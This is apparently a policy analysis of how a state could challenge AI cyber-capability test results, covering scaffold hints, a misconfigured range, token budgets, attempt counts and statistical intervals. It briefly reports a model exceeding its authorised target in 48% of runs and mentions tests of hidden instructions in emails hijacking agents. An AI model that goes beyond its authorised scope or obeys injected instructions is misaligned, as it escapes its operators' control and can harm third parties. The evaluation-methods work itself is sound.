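A scaffold or other aid is unfair if it did part of the work that the threshold requires of the model. A large scaffold effect alone does not show this. Most of the techniques in the AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol pass this test, such as prompts that encourage the model to break down a task, access to a command line, and several copies of the model criticising each other's work. The protocol also lists generating several answers and choosing the best, which is fair if the model chooses but not if the evaluator chooses using the answer key.

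| Aid | Leaves the work to the model | Does part of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Tells the model to plan before acting | Names the server or flaw to attack |
| Scaffold | Testers improved it on practice tasks | Testers improved it on the test itself |
| Human involvement | Someone restarts a crashed machine | Someone tells the model which route to abandon |
| Starting access | What the scenario describes | More than the scenario describes |
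| Reference material | General manuals | A page or file that contains the answer |
| Grader | Confirms that the model reached the goal | Accepts a result that the model did not achieve |

Some tests include hints as part of their published design. CAISI explains that ExploitBench gives the model the vulnerable software together with the patch that repairs it. The patch points to the flaw, so a high score shows only that the model can build an attack from a known flaw. An accused state could fairly object to a verdict that its model can find new flaws.

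CAISI also ran ExploitBench with a setting called AutoNudge, which, judging by its name, prompts a stalled model to keep going. A fixed message like that gives the model no information about the task. But a person who reads the model's work and tells it to try the mail server is adding expert judgement, and one such message invalidates the run if the threshold is for "unaided" capability. If the threshold instead concerns what a skilled attacker could do with the model, the evaluator needs to include that person in the test.

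Attackers also differ in how well they can write prompts, as the AI Security Institute points out, so the same prompt can be fair for one threshold and unfair for another. A prompt that sets out how a professional would order the stages of an intrusion is realistic if the treaty's threshold specifies a professional attacker. If the threshold specifies an amateur, the testers have supplied knowledge that the attacker would lack.

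Tuning a scaffold on the test is harder to spot, because instructions that look general can contain help specific to the test. In *ReCreate*, by Hao and colleagues, one AI agent improves another's scaffold. It reads the full record of a run, including the errors and the grader's output, works out why the run failed, and edits the prompts, tools or workflow. Because such edits can fit a single task too closely, the system pools proposed edits from many tasks, keeps those that reflect a wider pattern, and takes the final score from separate tasks.

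Without that separation, the optimiser could write the solution into the scaffold. If K3 kept failing at the same point on The Last Ones, for example, the optimiser might add a rule to check backup folders for passwords. That rule is a hint if the range keeps its next password in a backup folder, even though it sounds like general advice. A human engineer who builds a scaffold by watching models fail on one range can do the same by accident.

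Leaked answers raise a similar difficulty. Starace acknowledges that the public GAIA answers may have inflated the top scores of about 85% on the easier questions, but argues that memorised answers would not produce such large differences between scaffolds. This argument is weak when the model has web access, because it could find a published answer with one scaffold's tools and miss it with another's. GAIA also has a held-out test set with secret answers, which Starace planned to use as a check but did not.

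### The Zero Energy error

A recent British test contained a fault that an accused state would have used to contest the result. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the institute's hardest cyber range so far, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The range has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

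With safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But a misconfiguration had given the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They still had no login credentials. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI describes the models' starting position as "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold.

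The perfect record does not answer this objection, because all twelve runs shared the same misconfiguration. Twelve successes make luck a very unlikely explanation, but if each attack began with the extra access, the evaluator has shown only what the models can do from inside the network.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures help AISI's case more. If Sol had the same head start, as seems likely, the extra access was not enough to solve the range. The models that succeeded also formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before, so they evidently did much of the work themselves. But Sol's failures don't show whether those models could have succeeded without the head start.

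The error therefore invalidates only some conclusions. AISI concludes that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help, by routes that nobody had deliberately placed there. That holds if "compromise" means taking over a network from an existing foothold, which is also where The Last Ones starts by design. These runs would not support a claim that the models can break into such a network from the internet, unless the transcripts show a run that never used the extra access.

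OpenAI's "Critical" rating is a harder case. One criterion is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target, and AISI considers that its results show this. An accused state could reply that an attack that begins inside the network is not end-to-end. That objection seems fair, and it weakens Zero Energy's support for the rating, though OpenAI assigned the rating before AISI published.

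Rerunning the test twelve times with the access corrected would settle most of this for roughly $2,000, since Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI plans a more informative change for the next version, which will test a start outside the network and a start with a foothold separately.

### How to check whether an aid mattered

The simplest protection against a tuned scaffold is METR's separation of practice tasks from scored ones. AISI has several ranges, so it could build a scaffold on Cooling Tower and use it unchanged on The Last Ones. AISI's elicitation protocol also calls for a baseline, a pilot study, precautions against data leakage, and reporting of both negative and positive results. If researchers kept a dated record of every scaffold they tried, including the failures, an inspector could see which tasks shaped the final version.

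If the dispute is about a particular aid, the evaluator can remove it, keep everything else the same and rerun the test. The GAIA study shows why only one thing should change at a time. It changed the tools and the loop together, so nobody can tell how much of the 28-point gap came from each. The evaluator must also make sure that crashes are equally rare in both sets of runs.

When a model succeeds reliably with an aid, a few runs without it can show whether the aid matters. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, so its true success rate there is probably above 78%. If it then failed three times in a row without the extra access, chance would be a poor explanation, because a model with a 78% success rate fails three times in a row only about 1% of the time. K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, so a handful of failures without an aid would be almost no evidence that the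 aid mattered. Even if its true success rate is one in ten, K3 would have to fail 29 times in a row before chance became an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard.

The evaluator can also rerun the test with a plain public scaffold. Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, has a package of standard benchmarks that includes a ReAct scaffold, which Starace used without changes. If K3 finished The Last Ones with a scaffold like this, China could no longer blame a specially built one. A failure would be much less informative, because a plain scaffold can understate what a model can do. Opus lost 28 points on GAIA's harder questions when it used this scaffold, but its higher score was still genuine.

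A control run can catch faults that neither side suspects. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results for GLM-5.2 on two benchmarks to rule out errors in its own configuration. An evaluator could also run a weak model that ought to fail. If it finishes the range, the range probably contains a shortcut or the grader is broken.

None of these reruns replaces reading the transcript of the original success. For each step that mattered, the reader should be able to trace how the model got the information it used. If the model entered a password before it appeared in any output, or visited a page that discusses the test, that needs an explanation. The reader also has to check whether the model went outside the test. OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model will exceed its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI says that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went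 beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

Transcripts help only if they are complete. Starace's logs did not include the models' reasoning, so when a provider's filter blocked a response, nobody could identify the trigger afterwards. The adapter in the ARC-AGI-3 test has a similar problem, because outsiders cannot read the reasoning it carries between requests. An evaluator that uses such an adapter can measure the model better, but has a worse record of how the model succeeded.

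### What result would sustain the objection

To overturn a finding that its model can do the task, the accused state must show that the success depended on an aid and that the aid did work that the model must do itself to meet the threshold. Removing GPT-6 Astra's preserved reasoning cuts its score sharply, but the model produced that reasoning itself, so the objection fails. An objection to a hint also fails if the transcript shows that the model never used the hint.

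China's objection would succeed if, for instance, the transcript of K3's completed run showed that the prompt named a server to attack and that K3 went straight to it. The case would be stronger if comparison runs without the hint stalled at that server. K3 finished the range only once, so discrediting that run would leave the verdict unsupported. Mythos Preview finished it three times, so the same challenge would have to discredit all three runs.

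If the threshold compares models instead, the result China needs is a rerun in which equal prompts and scaffolds close the gap.

A successful objection of this kind removes the evidence that K3 is above the threshold without proving that K3 is below it. The sensible remedy is to correct the fault and run the test again.

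## Objecting to the inference budget

Even with fair tools and prompts, the evaluator has to decide when to stop a run. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens, so K3 might well have failed all ten of its attempts at the range if the limit had been 10 million tokens instead of 100 million. An accused state can therefore say, often correctly, that its model would have stayed below the threshold on a smaller budget. It is harder to determine whether the people the treaty is meant to guard against would use as many tokens as the evaluator did.

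### Why more tokens raise scores

A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first because longer tasks take far more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens any model needed to solve a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions, while a week-long task would take billions. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend.

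Extra tokens also let a model recover from a failed approach. If it uses 8 million tokens on a password it cannot crack, a cap of 10 million leaves only 2 million for trying something else. More tokens help only if the model can keep track of what it has already tried, and until late 2025 many models could not. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that recent models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed.

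A larger budget also lets a model submit an answer, reconsider it and submit another. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run, though a separate model ended the run if three in a row were essentially the same. Resubmission raised scores on all five benchmarks where they measured it. The gains ranged from 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

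### One curve, two verdicts

A success curve, S(t), gives the share of attempts that have succeeded by the time they have used t tokens:

S(t) = (attempts that succeeded within t tokens) ÷ (all attempts)

The curve starts at zero and can only rise or stay level. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. If the example model follows that pattern, it gains about 5.4 points per doubling. Suppose a treaty sets its threshold at a 20% success rate:

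| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 5% | Under |
| 10 million tokens | 17.5% | Under |
| 20 million tokens | 23% | Over |
| 50 million tokens | 30% | Over |

The curve crosses 20% at about 14 million tokens. Two evaluators who made no mistakes would therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model if one stopped at 10 million tokens and the other at 20 million.

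GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy show the same effect with time instead of tokens. The quickest of its 12 successful runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Thesis9. With a five-hour limit, the same runs would have scored zero. This only approximates a real five-hour test, because a model told about the limit might have worked differently.

### How much the usual limits hide

The June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues is the most systematic evidence on this. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted five benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, software and general academic knowledge. Each model made ten runs per task, five with oracle feedback and five without. The study's other two benchmarks came from AISI's earlier hacking tests.

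For the five main benchmarks, the researchers compared scores at the largest budget that published tests typically use with scores at a bigger one.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
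| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The spreads are nearly as large as the gains, so nobody can correct one model's score by adding or subtracting the average gain. The FrontierMath result is especially uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is tiny partly because its starting budget was already large. When AISI instead measured from 1 million to 10 million tokens, scores on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25%.

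Models had more room to improve on hacking tasks. The study included ten models' results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained puzzles in which the model breaks into a system to find a hidden string. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. In the earlier work with Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

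On The Last Ones, three of the five models in the study were still improving as they approached 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the oldest) because it seemed unable to get any further, and Mythos Preview (the newest) after completing most of the steps.

An accused state might prefer to cite *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), which found that performance plateaus past a certain number of tokens for models from every release period studied. That analysis relied heavily on exam-style questions, and its trend lines join the averages of different models at different budgets, so a flat or falling line could partly reflect weaker models using more tokens. AISI's curves are better evidence in a dispute about hacking because they follow each model separately, on tasks where the model can test an exploit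 and try again.

A low token budget can also distort a comparison between models. AISI estimates how long a hacking task, measured in human working time, a model can complete with 80% reliability. Raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increases this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the leading models, and by less for older ones. AISI used the 2.5-million limit when it compared open and closed models on 70 hacking tasks, which probably makes a trailing model look closer to the leader than it is. If a model crosses the threshold by matching the leader, the state behind the trailing model should ask for both to be tested with a larger budget.

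### What the budget counts

A limit of 100 million tokens may be less generous than it sounds, because much of the total may be the same text counted repeatedly. Suppose a model takes 100 turns, writing 1,000 tokens on each and getting 1,000 back from its tools. By the last turn, it is rereading almost 200,000 tokens of history. The run's total is about 10 million tokens, though the model wrote only 100,000 of them.

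CAISI reduces this distortion by giving each kind of token a different weight:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Unique input counts each piece of text once, while total input counts it every time the scaffold sends it. The table compares the 100-turn run with a hypothetical run in which the model reasons at much greater length. The table's costs use the prices CAISI listed for two models in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, assuming all reread text gets the cheaper cached rate.

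| | 100-turn run | Reasoning-heavy run |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.1 million | 2 million |
| Unique input | 0.1 million | 0.1 million |
| Total input | 9.9 million | 8 million |
| Plain total (output plus total input) | 10 million | 10 million |
| Weighted total | 0.32 million | 2.18 million |
| Cost with DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.66 | $7.25 |
| Cost with GPT-5.4 mini | $1.26 | $9.67 |

The two runs use the same number of plain tokens, but the second costs about 11 times as much with DeepSeek. CAISI limits its own capture-the-flag benchmark to 1 million weighted tokens, which would stop the second run before it was half finished. Under the same limit, the 100-turn run could continue to about turn 195, using 38 million plain tokens.

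No single set of token weights suits every model. With GPT-5.4 mini, rereading a token costs 1.7% as much as writing one, close to CAISI's 2%. With DeepSeek V4 Pro it costs 0.4%, so the formula weights rereading about five times as heavily as that model's prices justify. An accused state is unlikely to object to this, because its model would reach the limit sooner and probably score lower.

Limits on turns are harder to compare. CAISI allowed 300 messages per task on ExploitBench, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns in its tests. McFadyen and colleagues estimated from their own runs that a 50-turn limit on SWE-Bench Pro corresponds to about 473,000 tokens and a 250-turn limit to about 16 million. By that estimate, five times as many turns meant about 34 times as many tokens. A limit on time depends on how fast the hardware runs the model, so a state could lower its own model's score by using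 a slow server.

Money is closest to what an attacker cares about, but spending more does not always raise the score. In GPT-6 Astra's standard runs on ARC-AGI-3, medium reasoning effort scored 24 points lower than the highest level, yet ARC Prize reports that the medium runs cost $48,090 and the highest-effort runs $26,098. Presumably the model wasted fewer moves when it thought harder about each one.

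Anyone judging a budget objection should ask for separate counts of output, new input and reread input. They can use these to calculate cost and weighted tokens, but they can't recover the separate counts from a single total.

### Whether the actor could afford it

Anyone with a price list can check the claim that a budget is unrealistic. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that a 100-million-token range attempt cost AISI $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus. At the prices CAISI listed, 100 million DeepSeek tokens would cost $1.45 even if all of them were cached input, so to spend only $1.19, AISI must have paid less per token or used fewer tokens. An evaluator that reports a cost should also publish the price list and its date.

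If most attempts fail, the cost of one attempt understates the cost of getting a success. Irregular suggests using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If each attempt costs $85 and one in ten succeeds, the cost per success is $850.

The cost per success also depends on how many tokens the attacker allows each run before giving up. AISI and Irregular found that it starts high, because very short runs rarely succeed, falls as the limit rises, and eventually climbs again as the extra tokens go to runs that would fail anyway. Suppose a model never succeeds within 25 million tokens, succeeds 20% of the time within 50 million, and succeeds 25% of the time within 100 million. At $0.85 per million tokens, and charging every run at its full limit, a success costs about $213 with the 50 million limit and $340 with the 100 million limit.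 A sensible attacker would stop at 50 million, so the accused state cannot use the $340 figure to argue that the attack is too expensive.

AISI's capture-the-flag runs, which were limited to 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Even a billion tokens would cost about $850 at the Opus rate. The cost objection becomes serious when success is very rare. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts at $85 each, each success costs $85,000 on average, more than the $50,000 that the five criminals imagined earlier have. The objection is also stronger if the treaty limits the attacker's time, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours.

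Even a good objection that an attack costs too much weakens as prices fall. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on one general index of AI ability has fallen at a median rate of 73-fold a year. The estimate is very uncertain. A weighted average gives 32,000-fold, or 27-fold after removing one group of results that distorted it. Even if the cost fell only tenfold a year, an attack that costs $85,000 today would cost $8,500 in a year and $850 in two.

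These estimates track the cheapest model that reaches the score, so some of the fall in price comes from newer models replacing older ones. The price of running the model in dispute may fall more slowly. For a closed model, the evaluator could reasonably use current prices and repeat the calculation every few months, since the developer can still restrict access. For an open-weight model like K3, the evaluator should also consider prices several years ahead, because copies will still be available when running them is much cheaper.

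### Telling the model when it is right

Oracle feedback needs a separate test, because an affordable budget can still include help that no attacker would get. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9 when they did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without, and McFadyen and colleagues found no significant effect on the other three benchmarks. They left out the exam's multiple-choice questions because a model could have guessed the right option.

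Whether this feedback is fair depends on what a real attacker would find out and how quickly. Someone who tries a stolen password or an exploit learns at once whether it works. But someone following a model's instructions for making a toxin might spend weeks in a laboratory before discovering an error. If the testers revealed such an error within seconds, the accused state has a good objection. It may also have one in a hacking case if the model made hundreds of guesses without penalty, since a real system might lock the account or alert its defenders after a few.

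On The Last Ones, the feedback covered only whether the model had finished. That could prompt a model that had stolen the wrong data to keep looking, which a real thief might not know to do. It would not have helped the model find the next machine or break into it, so the objection is weak there.

The evaluator can test the objection by rerunning the task without feedback or by checking each model's first submission in the existing runs, which came before any feedback. But removing feedback creates a scoring problem. The study counted a run as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. An attacker might not know which answer to use. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks when only the first or last submission counted in the runs without feedback.

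### What the evaluator should report

Many published results omit the information needed to judge a budget objection. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that reported scores on their five main benchmarks and found that 69% gave no token limit, 77% gave no time limit and 46% did not say how many submissions the model could make.

An evaluator issuing a verdict should publish the whole success curve, mark where it crosses the threshold, and say whether it was still rising at the budget limit. To check for a continued rise, the study converts the gain from the final doubling of the budget into percentage points per tenfold increase and treats anything below one point as weak growth. The example model that reached 30% at 50 million tokens gained about 5.4 points in its final doubling, equivalent to 18 points per tenfold increase, so its curve was still rising steeply.

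| Success curve | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Crosses the threshold at a cost the actor can afford | The budget objection fails |
| Crosses it only at a cost the actor cannot afford | The objection succeeds until prices fall |
| Stays below it but is still rising at the limit | The evaluator has no basis for a verdict and should extend the runs |
| Stays below it and has levelled off | The result is evidence that the model is below the threshold in that set-up |

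A curve can also level off because of the test rather than the model, such as when there is a time limit or earlier work is poorly summarized, so the evaluator should say how the failed runs ended. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback ended because the model ran out of tokens. On HealthBench, every run without feedback ended because the model kept repeating itself, so a bigger budget alone would probably not have helped.

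AISI is developing ways to forecast high-budget performance from low-budget runs. Forecasts could help an evaluator decide whether a longer test is worth running, but a verdict should not rest on a forecast, because the accused state could fairly answer that its model has not yet succeeded.

Ten attempts are too few for a smooth curve. K3's curve would stay at zero until its one success and then jump to 10%, so nobody could tell whether it was still rising at 100 million tokens. The agencies could still report when the jump came. If K3 succeeded after 40 million tokens, for example, China could not complain that the 100-million-token limit had put its model over the threshold.

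## Objecting to the number and choice of attempts

K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. China could object that the successful run was luck, and it could also suspect that the evaluator made more than ten attempts. The evaluator can use statistics to address the first objection, but only its records can show how many attempts it made.

### Three scores from the same ten attempts

Evaluators often score repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The standard estimate comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Suppose an evaluator makes n attempts and c of them succeed. Now imagine drawing k of those attempts at random. There are C(n, k) possible draws, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of these, C(n − c, k) contain only failures. The chance of drawing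 at least one success is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

For K3, n is 10 and c is 1.

| k | Possible draws | Draws with only failures | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 10% |
| 5 | 252 | 126 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

An evaluator could publish any of these three figures without misreporting the data. The 100% figure is the least informative, because when k equals n the formula can only give 0% or 100%. If K3's true success rate is 10%, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65%. The formula would then give 100% in about 65% of tests and 0% in the rest, so no single test could give the correct figure, although the average over many tests would. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by making 200 attempts per task and keeping k at 100 or below.

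Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate, which is too low on average. For an observed rate of 10%, the formula gives 41% for five attempts and 65% for ten. An accused state might prefer these lower figures despite the bias.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" describes pass@k as the best of k attempts, chosen by an oracle that already knows the tests. The paper's strongest model solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it solved 77.5% when an oracle chose among them, but only 44.5% when the choice was based on the model's own confidence. Like oracle feedback, pass@k suits thresholds about hacking better than thresholds about advice that is slow to check.

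### What one success in ten can support

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval for K3's success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) packages this and other standard methods for AI evaluations. If the true rate were at the lower limit, ten attempts would produce one or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, they would produce one or none equally rarely. At this confidence level, the result settles whether K3's rate is above or below a threshold outside the interval, but not one inside it.

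| Threshold | What K3's ten attempts show |
|---|---|
| One genuine success | Met |
| Success rate of at least 1 in 1,000 | Met, since the whole interval is higher |
| Success rate of at least 20% | Undecided |
| Success rate of at least 50% | Not met, since the whole interval is lower |
| Even chance of success for an attacker with 10 attempts | Undecided, since the chance could be anywhere from 2.5% to 99.7% |
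| Even chance of success for an attacker with 580 attempts | Met, since the chance is 77% even at the lower limit |

Completion rates are also weak evidence for comparing models. Mythos Preview finished three of ten attempts, but if it and K3 had the same true completion rate, a gap at least as large as the one between them would still appear about 58% of the time. Under the same assumption, a gap as large as the one between K3 and the model that finished seven times would appear only about 2% of the time. The average number of steps completed is probably a better basis for comparison because it counts progress made in failed attempts.

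More attempts would narrow the interval. Ten successes in 100 attempts would give an interval of 5% to 18%. At $85 each, the attempts would cost about $8,500.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) warns that a single successful run "may reflect luck rather than robust capability". The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models. China could quote this warning against a finding that K3 attacks networks reliably, but not against a finding that it can attack them at all. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) observes that even one success in k attempts shows something qualitatively different from consistent failure.

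All of these calculations assume that the attempts are independent and can differ. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, because the higher setting produced more varied solutions. If China reran K3 at a very low temperature, ten attempts might repeat much the same approach, and ten failures would then provide little more evidence than one.

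### Best-of-k and cherry-picking

Evaluators who report a best-of-k score honestly also give the number of attempts, the number of successes and their reason for choosing k. Anyone can then recalculate the score for a different k. Evaluators are cherry-picking if they hide some of this information or use the results to decide what to count.

Choosing the best result can be legitimate if the final score comes from fresh data. CAISI did this when it tested whether hidden instructions in emails and documents could hijack an AI agent. It used one set of scenarios to choose the strongest of 31 public attacks against each model, then measured that attack's success on a separate set. An attack chosen because of lucky results would have to succeed again to produce a high score.

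The simplest abuse is hiding attempts. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. A hostile evaluator could select results in the same way to make a rival state's model look dangerous.

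Suppose the evaluator actually made 40 attempts with K3 and reported only the ten that included the success. The correct interval for the success rate would be 0.06% to 13%, which rules out 20%. However, the 30 hidden failures would not undermine a finding that K3 can finish the range at all.

An evaluator who stops at the first success and scores the model as one divided by the number of attempts also inflates the score. A model with a true success rate of 10% would score 26% on average. K3's evaluators probably did not do this, since other models had three, six and seven successes in ten attempts, which suggests that ten was their standard number.

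Evaluators can also drop failures by calling them technical errors. If K3's evaluator discarded four of the nine failures, the record would become one success in six attempts, with an interval of 0.4% to 64%, which no longer rules out a 50% success rate. AISI's perfect record for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy covers the 11 runs that finished, so a reader needs to know how many started and why any did not finish.

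An evaluator could also relabel a failed run as a debugging run, or count a debugging run because it succeeded. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to label each log as debugging, development or final testing, record the settings they tried and discarded, and state whether a score is pass@k or an average. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, but not China. The guide focuses on automated tests that are simpler than cyber ranges, but it says that many of its practices also apply to tests of agents.

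Like METR's guidelines, the guide separates tuning from scoring, and it suggests keeping 20 to 30% of the tasks for the final score. An evaluator cannot split a single range this way, but it can choose its settings after one batch of attempts, discard that batch and make new attempts for the score. This removes the advantage of a lucky batch, but not that of tuning the settings to that range.

### When to stop sampling

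An evaluator can stop testing early without biasing the result if it follows a suitable rule. Pilditch describes optstop, an AISI tool that tracks the range in which a model's score probably lies. It stops testing when that range is narrower than a width the evaluator chose in advance, or when further attempts have almost stopped narrowing it. In nine trials of about 2,000 planned runs each, the tool would have skipped 57% to 97% of the runs while changing the score by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

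Rare successes need more caution because a single one can be what a test is designed to detect, as AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the range by five before checking whether to stop. K3's observed rate of 10% is too high to trigger this safeguard.

The savings would probably be small on an expensive range. Pilditch's trials used 97% intervals with a target width of 5 percentage points. By a standard approximation, a model with a 10% success rate would need about 680 attempts to reach that width, but only about 40 to reach a width of 20 points. Pilditch also found in simulations that intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, so treaty drafters should not treat them as exact.

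A verdict must be either "over" or "under", so a rule that compares these two possibilities may suit it better. Pilditch traces this approach to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. Suppose the dispute is whether K3's success rate is 20% or 5%. A success is 4 times as likely if the rate is 20%, while a failure is 0.842 times as likely. One success and nine failures give a likelihood ratio of 4 × 0.842^9, or about 0.85, so the evidence is almost evenly balanced. To keep the risk of error near 5% in each direction, the evaluator would continue running attempts until the ratio reached 19 or fell to 1/19.

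Statisticians disagree about how much the stopping rule matters. Pilditch cites the Bayesian principle that conclusions should depend on the data and prior beliefs, not on why the researcher stopped. An evaluator that stopped when K3 succeeded could defend itself with this argument, but only if it disclosed every attempt.

### Luck with tasks and luck with attempts

On a benchmark with many tasks, a model can score well because it had a good run or because the tasks happened to suit it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these sources of uncertainty. With n tasks and K attempts at each:

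variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance between attempts ÷ K) ÷ n

More attempts at each task reduce only the part of a score's variance that comes from luck between attempts. In Miller's example, where the chance of success on each task is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, making two attempts per task instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and making four cuts it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds, and reducing the rest takes more tasks.

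Treating repeated attempts at one task as independent makes a score look too precise. If a model tries ten hacking tasks ten times each, always solving five of them and never solving the others, its score is 50%. The standard error, a measure of how far the score is likely to be from the true value, is 5 points if the evaluator treats the 100 attempts as independent, but about 17 points if the evaluator calculates it from the ten task averages.

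Related tasks cause the same problem. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, was 0.44 when each question counted as independent and 1.34 when the calculation allowed for shared passages. ExploitBench similarly awards up to 16 milestones for each of its 41 vulnerabilities, so treating these as 656 independent results would probably understate the uncertainty.

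### Two meanings of accuracy

Whether luck in the choice of tasks matters depends on which kind of performance the threshold concerns. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of tasks) from generalized accuracy (performance on all the tasks that could have been in the set). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, published it as NIST AI 800-3.

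Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider intervals than estimates of benchmark accuracy because they allow for the choice of tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An accused state will usually prefer the wider interval and the evaluator the narrower one, but which one applies should depend on the wording of the treaty.

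The imagined treaty's threshold is based on one fixed task, The Last Ones, so K3's ten attempts are directly relevant. If the threshold were "can attack small, weakly defended networks", the evaluator would need a sample of such networks, because even 1,000 attempts at one range would not show how much K3's success rate varies from network to network.

NIST AI 800-3 recommends a type of statistical model that estimates AI models' abilities and task difficulties together. Keller and colleagues tested it on 22 AI models and three benchmarks and found that it often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods. But it relies on more assumptions, which an accused state could challenge. If a verdict depends on the narrower interval, the evaluator should publish the simpler calculation too.

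Readers can't always tell what kind of variation a published error margin covers. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. Either the model reached almost the same number of milestones on every vulnerability, or the standard error covers only variation between repeated attempts. About two weeks later, the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI gave GLM-5.2 24% on the same benchmark. The 2.6-point difference is nearly three times the stated standard error, so the test conditions may also have changed.

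### Guard bands

A guard band requires a score to exceed the threshold by a margin that allows for measurement error. Manufacturers and regulators use guard bands to decide whether products meet a limit, and anti-doping laboratories use them for some substances. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide to such decisions, lists two versions. In guarded acceptance, an inspector passes an item only if it is inside the limit by a margin, while in guarded rejection the inspector fails an item only if it is outside the limit by a margin. A verdict that carries penalties is closer to guarded rejection, which protects the accused state from a borderline result.

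For example, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3 on CTF-Archive, CAISI's set of 285 capture-the-flag tasks. The standard error was 2.9, which is what one attempt per task would give. For one-sided 95% confidence, the evaluator multiplies the standard error by 1.645 to get a guard band of 4.8 points. A finding of "under" requires the same margin. The thresholds below are hypothetical.

| Threshold | GLM-5.2's score | Result |
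|---|---|---|
| 34 | 5.3 points above | Over |
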